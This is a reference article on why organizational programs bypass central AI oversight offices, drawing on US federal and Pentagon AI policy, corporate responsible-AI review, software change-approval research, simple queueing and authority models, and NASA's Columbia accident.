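# Why programs route around central AI oversight offices inside large organizations

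## Central AI oversight offices and how programs get around them

A central AI oversight office is an office, team or board that checks AI work across a whole organization from outside the units that do the work. Those units, called programs here, each have their own schedule and managers to satisfy. Examples include a military program buying an intelligence tool, a product team adding a chatbot, and a model team preparing a new model. Organizations usually have a written rule that programs must submit certain kinds of AI to the office before using or releasing them. Some programs route around the office, either by skipping this step or by completing it in a way that gives reviewers no chance to change anything.

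Three kinds of office matter most. A ministry may have a policy office, such as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) describes its recent renaming to Super Intelligence Office. A company may have a responsible AI team, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which runs a program that received more than 450 cases of high-impact AI use between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, may have a safety board that signs off on releases, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a launch.

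### What an office holds

The weakest power an oversight office can hold is guidance. It writes standards and training material, and programs apply them as they see fit. With review, the office examines a particular system and gives an opinion. Sign-off makes that opinion a required step, and a veto lets the office stop the system. Sign-off is easy to confuse with a veto, but an official who must sign a form and would have to persuade a superior before withholding the signature has only sign-off.

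An office with its own budget can hire testers without asking the programs to pay for them. Its reporting line determines who hears its objections, and people inside organizations infer a good deal from it. When the Pentagon moved the CDAO further from its top officials, one critic took the move as a message that the work was no longer a priority, while supporters expected a stronger "innovation engine", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. At Microsoft, a council under the company's president and its chief technology officer meets quarterly on responsible AI, and the leaders of that work also report to a board committee.

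Strong written commitments can still leave unclear who holds a power. In a statement in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft promises to further review any model it rates as high or critical risk, and to pause development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce the risk. That promise binds the company, but for a program it matters who can order the pause and whether the order would stand.

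*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Its examples include shareholders who have limited control over a board of directors and top executives who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. An AI oversight office can likewise hold a veto it never uses because only the program's staff understand the system. An office without a veto can still shape a release if the chief executive trusts the person who runs it.

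A central AI office can act as a gatekeeper, whose approval a program needs before it may proceed, or as a service provider, offering tools, tests and advice that programs may take or leave. In April 2025 the US government recast its agencies' chief AI officers as service providers, at least in its language. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) called them "change agents", and MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, quoted the rest of the line as "rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

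The powers of chief AI officers changed less than the language describing them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memo behind the fact sheet, was written by the director of the White House budget office. It lets chief AI officers certify pilots and reopen decisions that a system falls outside the stricter rules, and only they can grant waivers from the safety requirements. Microsoft's office has a similarly mixed role. Its staff review products before release, and the company also gives product teams a central testing platform and training.

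### Five ways around, and how each differs from delegation

Organizations delegate on purpose, so the absence of central review is weak evidence that a program avoided it. Vought tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of an AI system, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the mission the system serves. These officials are often the people who most want the system running. The delegation may be unwise, but a program that follows this rule is not routing around the central office.

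Delegation is legitimate when a person entitled to decide hands the decision down openly and in advance, and the center can still see what happens and take the decision back. Aghion and Tirole use the word more strictly, for cases where the superior can no longer overrule the subordinate, but few AI offices face delegation of that kind. The US federal rules are a convenient test case because so much of the procedure is public. They focus on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to put tests, impact assessments and other safeguards in place for such systems or stop using them.

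A program can avoid review by not disclosing a system, or by deciding on its own that the system doesn't need review. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study which found that nearly half of federal agencies had not published a required inventory of their AI uses, although they were demonstrably using machine learning. An agency failing to report is somewhat different from a program hiding a system from its own agency's office, but in either case a reviewer can hardly examine a system that nobody has listed.

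Reclassifying a use as not high-impact is a less visible way around an oversight office. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies had done by the April deadline. The Department of Energy had reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records management system. Either change may have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. It matters more whether the chief AI officer learned of the change and could reverse it. For the types of use that Vought presumes to be high-impact, an official who concludes otherwise must notify that officer in writing.

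Hiring software is harder to classify. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI for evaluating job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A hiring office that takes this advice to its chief AI officer and gets agreement is using a delegated judgment. If it asks nobody, it is treating tentative advice as an exemption, though applicants might not notice any difference.

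**Programs can avoid full paperwork by calling a release a test or pilot.** Organizations need room to try things before the paperwork is done, but a release labeled as a test can still reach the whole public. In March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use under the label "experimental". According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the head of product for Gemini gave that label as the reason for not publishing a model card, the document in which a developer reports on a model's safety. Fortune reported that Google called claims of broken commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) covers an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers repeated the accusation in August. The dispute was about a missing public report and isn't evidence that Google skipped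 its internal review, but it does show how a developer can use a label to justify missing documentation even after a model is open to everyone.

Some releases described as restricted do limit access. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 and gave it only a limited release, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Microsoft first offered MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026 after broader testing. Vought's conditions for federal pilots would distinguish limited releases from broader ones in most cases. A pilot is exempt from the minimum safeguards only if it is small and short, the chief AI officer has certified it, the agency tracks the certification centrally, people can opt in or out where possible, and the program still applies the safeguards where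 practicable.

FedScoop found that by the April deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs had moved four high-impact uses from "deployed" back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, so the requirements no longer applied. This followed the rules for systems that fall short if staff stopped using the tools, but it was a bypass if anyone kept using one under the new label. The inventory entry could look the same in both cases.

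Every hierarchy lets a program appeal to a superior when it disagrees with the oversight office, and it should, because an office that nobody could overrule would end up running the programs itself. Vought requires the larger agencies to have an AI governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or someone of equal rank, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board can hear a dispute with the reviewer present. An appeal becomes a bypass when the superior decides before the office has finished its work, or hears only the program's side.

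If a deputy secretary reads the office's objection, disagrees with it and approves the system in writing, she is using her formal authority. If she does this twenty times out of twenty, no single decision is improper, but the review is a formality because program staff will have noticed by then that an objection has no consequences for them.

**Obtaining a waiver.** A waiver is official permission to skip a requirement, so a program that gets one appears to have gone through the office. Vought allows a waiver only after a written finding, based on a risk assessment of the system, that compliance would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The chief AI officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and, as far as law and policy allow, publish a summary. The National Archives is stricter and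 lets its officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

The Department of Homeland Security, by contrast, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its revised directive, including the prohibitions on certain uses. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported the change, which has been in force since September 2026. Tom Bowman of the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a prohibition with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he told the outlet. The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but another critic expected any competent officer to be able to argue around that requirement.

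The provision by itself grants formal authority and is not a bypass, but much depends on how it is used. A waiver for one named system, with reasons that people outside the office can read and contest, is delegation. A standing permission for some branch of the department to ignore a prohibition would make the rule ineffective there, even though it formally remained in force.

Agencies have made little use of waivers so far. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with one in force, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The low number is weak evidence of good compliance, because a program that has the choice has an obvious reason to reclassify its system instead. Reclassifying takes the system out of the rules, while a waiver keeps it under them and requires yearly recertification.

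**Choosing one's own reviewer.** A program may accept review but arrange for a colleague to do it. Federal rules have moved some way toward permitting this. Langevin explains that the Biden administration required an evaluation by the chief AI officer or an advisory board, while the 2025 memo accepts any independent reviewer within the agency who did not help develop the system.

Microsoft places "responsible AI champions" inside its product groups to help apply the company's standard day to day, and the most sensitive uses still go to the central office. Employees answer a short set of factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements for that release's level of risk, with quality checks on the result. As Microsoft describes it, this is delegation, although the champions could look like a product group's own reviewers. It would no longer be delegation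 if a product group could choose its own champion, set that person's pay and keep the findings to itself.

### A model of the program's choice

All five routes save a program something, and a short inequality helps to keep track of what. The model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A program submits to review when

s + qF > cW + k

where

- s is the value to the program of the help the office gives;
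- q is the chance that someone discovers a bypass and punishes it;
- F is the cost to the program if that happens;
- c is the cost of a month's delay;
- W is the wait for review, in months;
- k is the expected cost of the changes the office may demand, or of a refusal.

The left side is what a program gains by submitting, which is the help it receives plus the expected penalty it avoids. The right side is what submitting costs. Suppose s = 50, q = 0.2, F = 1,000, c = 200, W = 1 and k = 100, with dollar amounts in thousands. Submitting is then worth 50 + 200 = 250 and costs 200 + 100 = 300, so the program bypasses the office. Any one of three changes would reverse the decision.

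| Change | Gain from submitting | Cost of submitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 300 | Bypass |
| Wait falls to half a month (W = 0.5) | 250 | 200 | Submit |
| Chance of punishment rises to 0.3 (q = 0.3) | 350 | 300 | Submit |
| Help becomes worth 150 (s = 150) | 350 | 300 | Submit |

The program is indifferent at a wait of three-quarters of a month, a q of 0.25 or an s of 100, so small reforms are enough in this example. Their effects are also hard to separate. If an office halves its wait and releases a useful testing tool in the same quarter, it can't tell from a rise in submissions which change caused it.

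A veto raises k, because a program that submits now risks refusal. Refusals do happen. OpenAI scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns in internal testing, Zeff reported in The Wall Street Journal (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If a new veto doubles k to 200 in the example, submission costs 400, and q has to exceed 0.35 before the program will submit. A veto therefore drives programs away unless the organization also gets better at catching those that don't submit. An office avoids this problem if its approval unlocks the servers on which a system must run, because bypassing the office becomes nearly impossible.

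The routes around an oversight office change the terms. Calling a release a pilot lowers q because nobody can be sure a violation has occurred, and a valid waiver removes F.

The inequality includes harm to outsiders only so far as it affects the program, through a penalty or through help in avoiding an embarrassment. The model also predicts only whether a program submits, and a program may submit willingly to an office that has no real authority, because k is then close to zero.

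Each of the four common explanations for why programs route around review can be read as a claim about which term matters most. If review is too slow, the main term is cW. If reviewers cannot stop anything, it is qF, because a program loses almost nothing by ignoring them. If reviewers are of no use to programs, s is too small to justify going through review. The fourth explanation, that leaders want only the appearance of oversight, also implies a small qF, but one that leaders keep small on purpose. Programs can therefore behave identically under the second and fourth explanations, and the way to distinguish them is to look at what leaders do after someone shows them the gap in oversight.

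## The view that slow review drives programs away

Some officials think programs avoid review mainly because it takes too long. US defense secretary Pete Hegseth made this view policy on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He ordered the department to eliminate "blockers", and his list covers most of the points where someone can stop an AI system: data sharing, approvals to operate on a network, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and any other policy that slows experimentation and fielding.

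Hegseth weighs these checks against the danger of fielding AI systems late. He argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech three days later, he said the department would treat such barriers as operational risks and not merely as bureaucratic inconveniences, Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo requires new commercial models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and it gives anyone who denies the CDAO's request for data seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary.

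### The case for speed

Supporters of the strategy can point to a long record of good technology that few soldiers ever used. The Pentagon usually fails at adopting technology rather than inventing it, according to *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026), by the foreign policy think tank FPRI. The paper describes the strategy as an attempt to remove the practical obstacles that keep a successful project in one part of the department from spreading to the rest.

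Even critics of the strategy accept much of this. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of many internal barriers long overdue. They report that a single authority to operate, the certification that a system is secure enough for a government network, can take twelve to eighteen months. In a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, nobody reported getting one in under six months. Military services are supposed to be able to accept each other's certifications, but they often repeat the whole review. AI companies update their models every few months, so a version may be obsolete before it is certified. A program that has to field a new model within 30 days can't wait a year for approval, so it needs a waiver, someone else's certification or a way around the review.

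These figures are the best available on delay at the Pentagon, but they come from cybersecurity reviews, which check whether a system endangers its host network. A central AI oversight office checks whether the system works and whom it might harm. Security certification is also hard to avoid, because a program usually can't connect to the network without it. Long waits for certification may therefore delay systems more often than they lead programs to skip review.

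Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, instead criticizes how the Pentagon organizes AI. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*, he says the department tends to create standalone programs for new technologies and then central offices, such as the CDAO, to oversee them. He compares AI to electricity, which many systems need, and would rather see programs that use AI than "AI programs". He thinks the CDAO should concentrate on data instead of serving as a clearinghouse for everything.

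Clark's comparison matters for waiting times, though he didn't discuss them. If nearly every system comes to contain AI, an office that must approve all AI will receive nearly every system. He left open how the military should check that an AI system's results are accurate, and whether that requires separate testing before anyone relies on the system.

### What the Barrier Removal Board may do

Hegseth's main tool against delay is the Barrier Removal Board, which the under secretary for research and engineering sets up and which meets monthly. Under the memo, the board may waive non-statutory requirements, which rest on the department's own policy and not on an act of Congress. It can therefore waive a test required only by an internal rule, but not one required by law. It may also escalate other blockers for immediate resolution, which according to Lopez means taking them to the deputy secretary.

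The memo has no criteria for granting a waiver and doesn't require an expiry date or any of the safeguards that Vought attaches to waivers by chief AI officers. The board is also under an official whose job is to speed things up. A companion memo made this under secretary the department's only chief technology officer and created a second group to clear "bureaucratic blockers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. The under secretary oversees the CDAO and receives monthly reports on how fast the leading AI projects are moving. At the Department of Homeland Security, the power to waive at least belongs to the chief AI officer, who is responsible for the rules.

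### Why waits explode near full capacity

A review office can seem to cope well for years and then become very slow after a modest rise in demand. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why. In the simplest standard model, cases arrive at random, wait in one line, and take varying amounts of time to review (formally, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution). If the office can complete m cases a month and a cases arrive, with a smaller than m, the mean time from submission to decision is

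W = 1/(m − a)

For an office that can complete 10 cases a month, this gives the following waits.

| Arrivals per month | Capacity in use | Mean number of cases in the office | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 0.5 months |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 months |
| 9.9 | 99% | 99 | 10 months |

Arrivals rise by less than a quarter from the top row to the bottom, but the wait grows twentyfold. In every row, the review itself takes a tenth of a month on average, or about three days, and the rest of the wait is time in line.

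The derivation starts from the fact that, over a long period, the office goes from n cases to n + 1 as often as it goes back. Having n + 1 cases is therefore a/m times as likely as having n, and summing over all n gives a mean of a/(m − a) cases in the office. By Little's law, dividing this mean by the arrival rate, a, gives the mean time each case spends there.

Reviews back up because reviewers can't save the unused time from a quiet week for the rush that follows. An office with spare capacity clears the rush quickly, while one near its limit is still working through it when the next one comes.

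The model is crude. If every review took the same time, the wait before a review began would be half as long, though it would rise just as steeply. The bottom row is a long-run average, and an office that started with no backlog would need decades to reach a ten-month wait. In practice, people react long before then by adding reviewers, dropping requirements or no longer submitting.

AI is increasing the number of submissions in at least one kind of review, code review. Spotify's engineers more than doubled the number of code changes they merged each month after adopting AI tools, so the company reexamined its quality and reliability controls, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*, described similar pressure on reviewers across software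 teams. Checking code is a smaller job than judging whether an AI system is safe to release, but more submissions lengthen the wait in both. If submissions doubled at an office using 45 percent of its capacity of 10 reviews a month, the wait would go from under a week to a month.

### How programs respond to the queue

In the example from the previous section, a program was indifferent between submitting and bypassing when the wait was 0.75 months. Suppose that programs like this one have 12 cases ready each month and that the office can review 10. If they submitted all 12, the backlog would grow by two cases a month. Instead, programs begin to go around the office once the wait passes 0.75 months, and enough of them do so to keep it there. If a is the number of cases submitted each month, the wait is 1/(10 − a) months. Setting this equal to 0.75 gives about 8.7 cases submitted each month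 and 3.3 that bypass the office.

If the office hires more reviewers and raises its capacity to 12 cases a month, submissions rise to about 10.7, and 1.3 cases a month still go around it. The wait stays at 0.75 months because programs that used to stay away take up the new capacity, much as extra drivers fill a widened road. A manager who judged the hiring by waiting times would conclude that it had achieved nothing, although the office now sees two more cases every month. Waits start to fall only when capacity passes about 13.3 cases a month and every program is already submitting its cases.

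Unlike the identical programs in this example, real programs differ in how much they lose from delay, and those that lose the most would leave first. These may well be the programs with the most users or the most urgent missions, in which case their missing reviews would matter more than those of typical programs.

Another remedy is to sort cases into risk tiers, so that fewer need a full review. Blavatnik School of Government's *The 30-Day problem* points out that the European Union's AI Act sets requirements in advance for each category of risk instead of having officials approve every deployment. Suppose half of the 12 cases are low-risk and get a same-day check. The other six then wait 1/(10 − 6), or 0.25 months, and every program submits. Even if the quick checks take a quarter of the reviewers' time, those six wait about 0.67 months, which is still below the limit.

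That result assumes serious cases take no longer to review than the rest, which is unlikely. If they take three times as long as low-risk cases, and the average across all 12 is still a tenth of a month, the office can complete only 6.7 serious cases a month. If programs submitted all six, the wait would be 1.5 months, so they submit about 5.3. More systems get some kind of check than before, but every case that still bypasses the office is serious. An office that introduces tiers therefore has to spend the time it saves on serious cases, and may also need to hire people to review them.

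Tiers also give programs a reason to reclassify their systems as low-risk. The temptation grows with the difference in review time, such as a same-day check for one tier and a wait of several weeks for another, so someone outside the program needs to assign the tiers, or at least recheck a sample of the assignments.

### What research on software teams found

The best-known evidence that outside approval slows work without making it safer comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. It surveys people who work in software about their teams' lead time, which is how long a change takes to go from finished code to live use, and their change fail rate, which is the share of releases that need immediate repair.

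DORA's researchers also asked who approves changes. Many companies send them to a manager or a change approval board, a committee outside the team that wrote the code. The survey's other options included approval for high-risk changes only and review by a teammate, according to *Management Practices for Software*, a set of study notes on the research. Forsgren, Humble and Kim found in *Accelerate* that teams with outside approval had longer lead times, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, while their change fail rate was no better. *Accelerate* concludes that such approval was "worse than having no change approval process at all".

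Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle (2019) repeated the test in the *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*, using six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. In a passage quoted by the software company Redgate, they report no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failures. They also found support for the hypothesis that requiring several signatures for each release leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to break something and harder to repair.

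DORA still recommends review. Its *Streamlining change approval* advises that a colleague review every change, that automated tests catch common faults, and that teams flag high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. The approval board still helps coordinate teams and make decisions that trade risk against time to market. DORA also found that teams performed better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even when the process was formal. An oversight office could try this with very little effort by telling programs what to submit and when to expect an answer.

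In more recent surveys, speed looks less safe. Fast teams used to have fewer failures as well, but in 2024 the middle group had a lower change fail rate than the high-performing group, according to DX's *2024 DORA report* (2024). In DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey of nearly 5,000 respondents, AI use went with both faster delivery and more instability. DORA attributed the instability to teams speeding up before their underlying systems could safely handle it. A DevOps Paradox podcast episode, *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), summarized a May 2026 DORA report as warning that organizations without strong reviews multiply their problems when they adopt AI. Yet DORA's lead, Harvey (2026), in *AI is an Amplifier*, counted code reviews among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders must get beyond. The two positions are compatible if the aim is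 to make review both stronger and faster, which is harder than abolishing a committee.

### Why the software findings may not apply to severe harms

In the surveys, teams that need outside approval tend to deliver software more slowly. The surveys don't measure whether teams evade approval, so they support only part of the view that slow review drives programs away. The finding that approval doesn't reduce failures is also weaker than it looks, because it is based on a correlation. DORA observes that organizations often respond to unstable software by adding approvals. If companies with unstable software are the ones that set up approval boards, a board could prevent many failures and its company could still have the same failure rate as a more stable company without a board, so the survey would miss the benefit.

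The change fail rate is a particularly poor guide to rare disasters. In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 releases, of which 500 fail in ordinary ways and one causes a catastrophe. A reviewer who prevented half of all such catastrophes would lower the expected fail rate from 5.01 percent to 5.005 percent, a difference no survey could detect. But if the catastrophe did 100,000 times as much damage as an ordinary failure, it would account for more than 99 percent of the total harm.

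DORA's recommended alternative also depends on small changes, quick feedback and fast repair. It suits a website, where a team can withdraw a bad release within minutes, but Kane and Chaudhry give a military case where nobody could do that. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries running in a largely automatic mode shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades, yet a Defense Science Board task force found that operators had no way to question the system when its assumptions stopped holding.

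The reviewers DORA describes may also differ from good AI reviewers. DORA criticizes approval boards partly because people so far removed from a change may not understand what it will do. That criticism applies to an AI oversight office that only reads forms, but much less to one whose staff run their own experiments on the system. Experiments take time, however, so capacity again becomes a problem.

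### The dispute over waivers

Jessica Tillipman, a law professor at George Washington University, objects that Hegseth's strategy makes governance a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. She told Kirkland (2026), in *Professor*, that the memo lets a board waive requirements but does not mention compensating controls, the substitute safeguards that would cover the same risk. She is also concerned that the memo requires "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts. "Oversight becomes something the government must justify adding," she said, and she expects the change to affect audit rights and testing obligations in every AI purchase. Meanwhile, retirements and buyouts are reducing the number of contracting staff who would have to provide that justification.

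She argues that a board created to remove barriers may shift the burden of proof. Normally a program has to explain why it should skip a test, but with such a board, the tester may have to explain why the test should stay. This can change behavior even if the board grants few waivers. A program manager who expects to get a waiver if necessary has little reason to fear being caught without a review, so F, the penalty for being caught, falls even for programs that never apply.

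Hegseth's reply to such criticism is in the January memo and speech. He believes delay also causes deaths in a war, so the department should weigh risks as if it were already fighting one. He said its AI must still operate securely and within the law, and the board has no power over statutes. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats delay as harmless, but it leaves open what should replace a safeguard the board has waived.

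Kane and Chaudhry accept the need for speed but think the Pentagon has misdiagnosed the delay. The board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem", they write. Demand for review has risen while capacity has fallen. In May 2026 the department increased the number of frontier AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. A year earlier, Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by roughly half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the department's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. In June a presidential memorandum called for both faster deployment and assurance that AI is reliable and controllable, but it named no office to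 provide that assurance and directed no money to it.

To speed up security certification for models that change often, Kane and Chaudhry would make provisional certification the default, with continuous monitoring afterward. They would not relax capability evaluation, which tests whether a system does what its vendor claims and how it fails. The most recent public test of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, shows why. In that 2024 test, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether the gap has narrowed.

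They also argue that skipping evaluation can slow adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. There is little sign yet that waivers alone make programs faster. The department missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, and by mid-August it had said nothing about their status. This is weak evidence against the strategy, since the reasons for the delay are unknown.

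Whether a waiver does harm depends on which requirement it removes. Waiving a second security review of a system that another service has already certified shortens the queue and loses little. But if the board waives the only independent test of a targeting model, the program has avoided review with official permission. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a list of the waivers the board has granted since January 2026. Kane and Chaudhry credit the board with starting to remove barriers but do not name any requirement it has lifted, so outsiders can't tell which kind of waiver is more common. A list of the waived requirements and anything that replaced them would settle much of the argument between Tillipman and the department.

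## The view that reviewers are bypassed because they cannot stop anything

Some people think programs bypass central reviewers because the reviewers cannot stop them. A program manager listens to whoever controls the program's money, schedule and release, and most central reviewers control none of these. Programs follow a review when it suits them, perhaps because it agrees with their plans or protects them from blame if something goes wrong. Otherwise they go ahead anyway. Speeding up reviews does little if programs can still ignore the objections.

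Few would dispute that managers attend to the people who fund them and set their deadlines, but the claim that reviewers cannot stop anything does not hold for every office. Under Vought's memo, for example, only an agency's chief AI officer can waive the federal safety requirements. The argument also assumes that executives leave reviewers to enforce their own findings. An office does not need powers of its own if a deputy secretary withholds money from every program it has criticized.

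An economic model and three American cases from outside AI suggest that giving reviewers a veto helps much less than they might expect, so weak powers are probably not the only reason programs bypass them.

### What a veto is worth without information

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The superior learns each project's payoffs with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate learns them with probability e. Both probabilities rise with effort, which both dislike exerting.

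The superior has formal authority, so if she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it, because choosing without information could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore decides in (1 − E)e of cases. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

Suppose the superior is an oversight office and the subordinate is a program, with E = 0.2 and e = 0.9.

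| Who is informed | Share of cases | Who decides if the office has the last word | Who decides if the program has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 18% | Office | Program |
| Office only | 2% | Office | Office, by suggestion |
| Program only | 72% | Program | Program |
| Neither | 8% | Nothing goes ahead | Nothing goes ahead |

In the model, the office decides 20 percent of cases and the program 72 percent, although the office can always overrule the program. With effort held fixed, removing that right would change who decides in only 18 percent of cases. If the two sides want the same project in half of those, the outcome would change in 9 percent of all cases. The model also overstates the office's power, since a superior can choose a different project, while most oversight offices can only refuse the one proposed.

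Aghion and Tirole also show what keeps E low. A superior with too many subordinates has little time for each and endorses projects she would otherwise have rejected. She also stops investigating and approves a product earlier if it will soon be obsolete. The previous section treated an overloaded office as one with a long queue. But if a deadline forces the office to answer, it approves systems it has barely examined, and its waiting times stay short despite the overload.

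Closer checking has a cost as well. The program chooses its effort so that

(1 − E)b = g′(e)

where b is the program's benefit from getting its favorite project and g′(e) is the cost of a little more effort. A higher E lowers the left side, so e falls. The program does less work on its proposals because the office is more likely to overrule them. As an illustration, let the cost of effort rise with the square of e. If the office raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, the program's e drops from 0.9 to about 0.56. The office now decides half of all cases, but the share in which nobody understands the options grows from 8 to 22 percent.

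This result applies to choices where nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Aghion and Tirole contrast it with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling, and closer checking makes people behave better. AI review involves both kinds of work. An office has to worry about discouraging initiative when it second-guesses a product's design, but has little reason to when it is monitoring, such as checking whether a program ran a required test.

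A program may also hide what it knows. In the model, a subordinate gains from informing his superior only if β, the share of his benefit he expects to keep when she chooses, is greater than e. If e is 0.9, the program gains from volunteering information only if it expects to keep more than 90 percent of its benefit. An office with a veto over a program with different goals can therefore be less informed than it would be as an adviser.

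In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the superior accepts proposals blindly because even the subordinate's favorite project does her no harm. They add in a footnote that if one of the projects would harm her, and the subordinate can produce evidence that she can verify, she can refuse everything until he rules that project out. Safety review is much closer to this case. An office that knows little about a system can still require evidence from the program before approving it, provided that the office can recognize good evidence and that the system cannot be released without its approval.

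### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

NASA's headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness for the space shuttle, but it did little to protect Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure contributed as much to the accident as the foam did.

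Money was a large part of the problem. Each program decided how much safety work to "buy" from the safety organization at its NASA center, so programs paid the salaries of the people who checked them. Safety staff also lacked the means to run their own detailed analyses, so they could either rubber-stamp the program's engineering or argue against it in a committee where the other side almost always had more information. They were like the uninformed superior in the model, but with the added problem of depending on their subordinate for money.

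One division chief at Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters at critical points in the safety process. He ran a pre-launch review for headquarters that required him to give an independent assessment of his own activities. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

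While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing. Shuttle program managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without images that could have helped them do so. The safety staff assigned to the mission were largely silent. The accident investigation board thought a healthy organization would have demanded proof that the shuttle was safe, and wrote that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

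NASA had received similar warnings for decades. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA create separate safety offices, but their funding stayed linked to the programs. After NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff at the centers still depended on program money. Congressional auditors urged central funding in 1990, but NASA never adopted it.

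The board recommended an independent technical authority for the shuttle. It would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that each launch was ready, and have sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board reverses this arrangement by putting waivers under an official responsible for speed.

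The board based its design on organizations it thought handled danger well. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently verifies Air Force launches and has its own laboratories. The board credited it with helping keep the failure rate of the rockets it checked to 2.9 percent, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Differences in rockets and customers could explain some of that gap.

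To keep NASA from shelving the idea, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board asked for a detailed plan before the shuttle flew again and annual progress reports to Congress. NASA accepted the diagnosis in its follow-up review and listed the need for systematic checks and balances as an agency-wide theme. It created independent engineering capacity and returned to flight in July 2005, according to BTW Media. By then, an outside task group had judged that NASA met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before launch. On that flight, the shuttle Discovery shed a large piece of foam from a different part of the tank, and NASA stopped again to redesign it.

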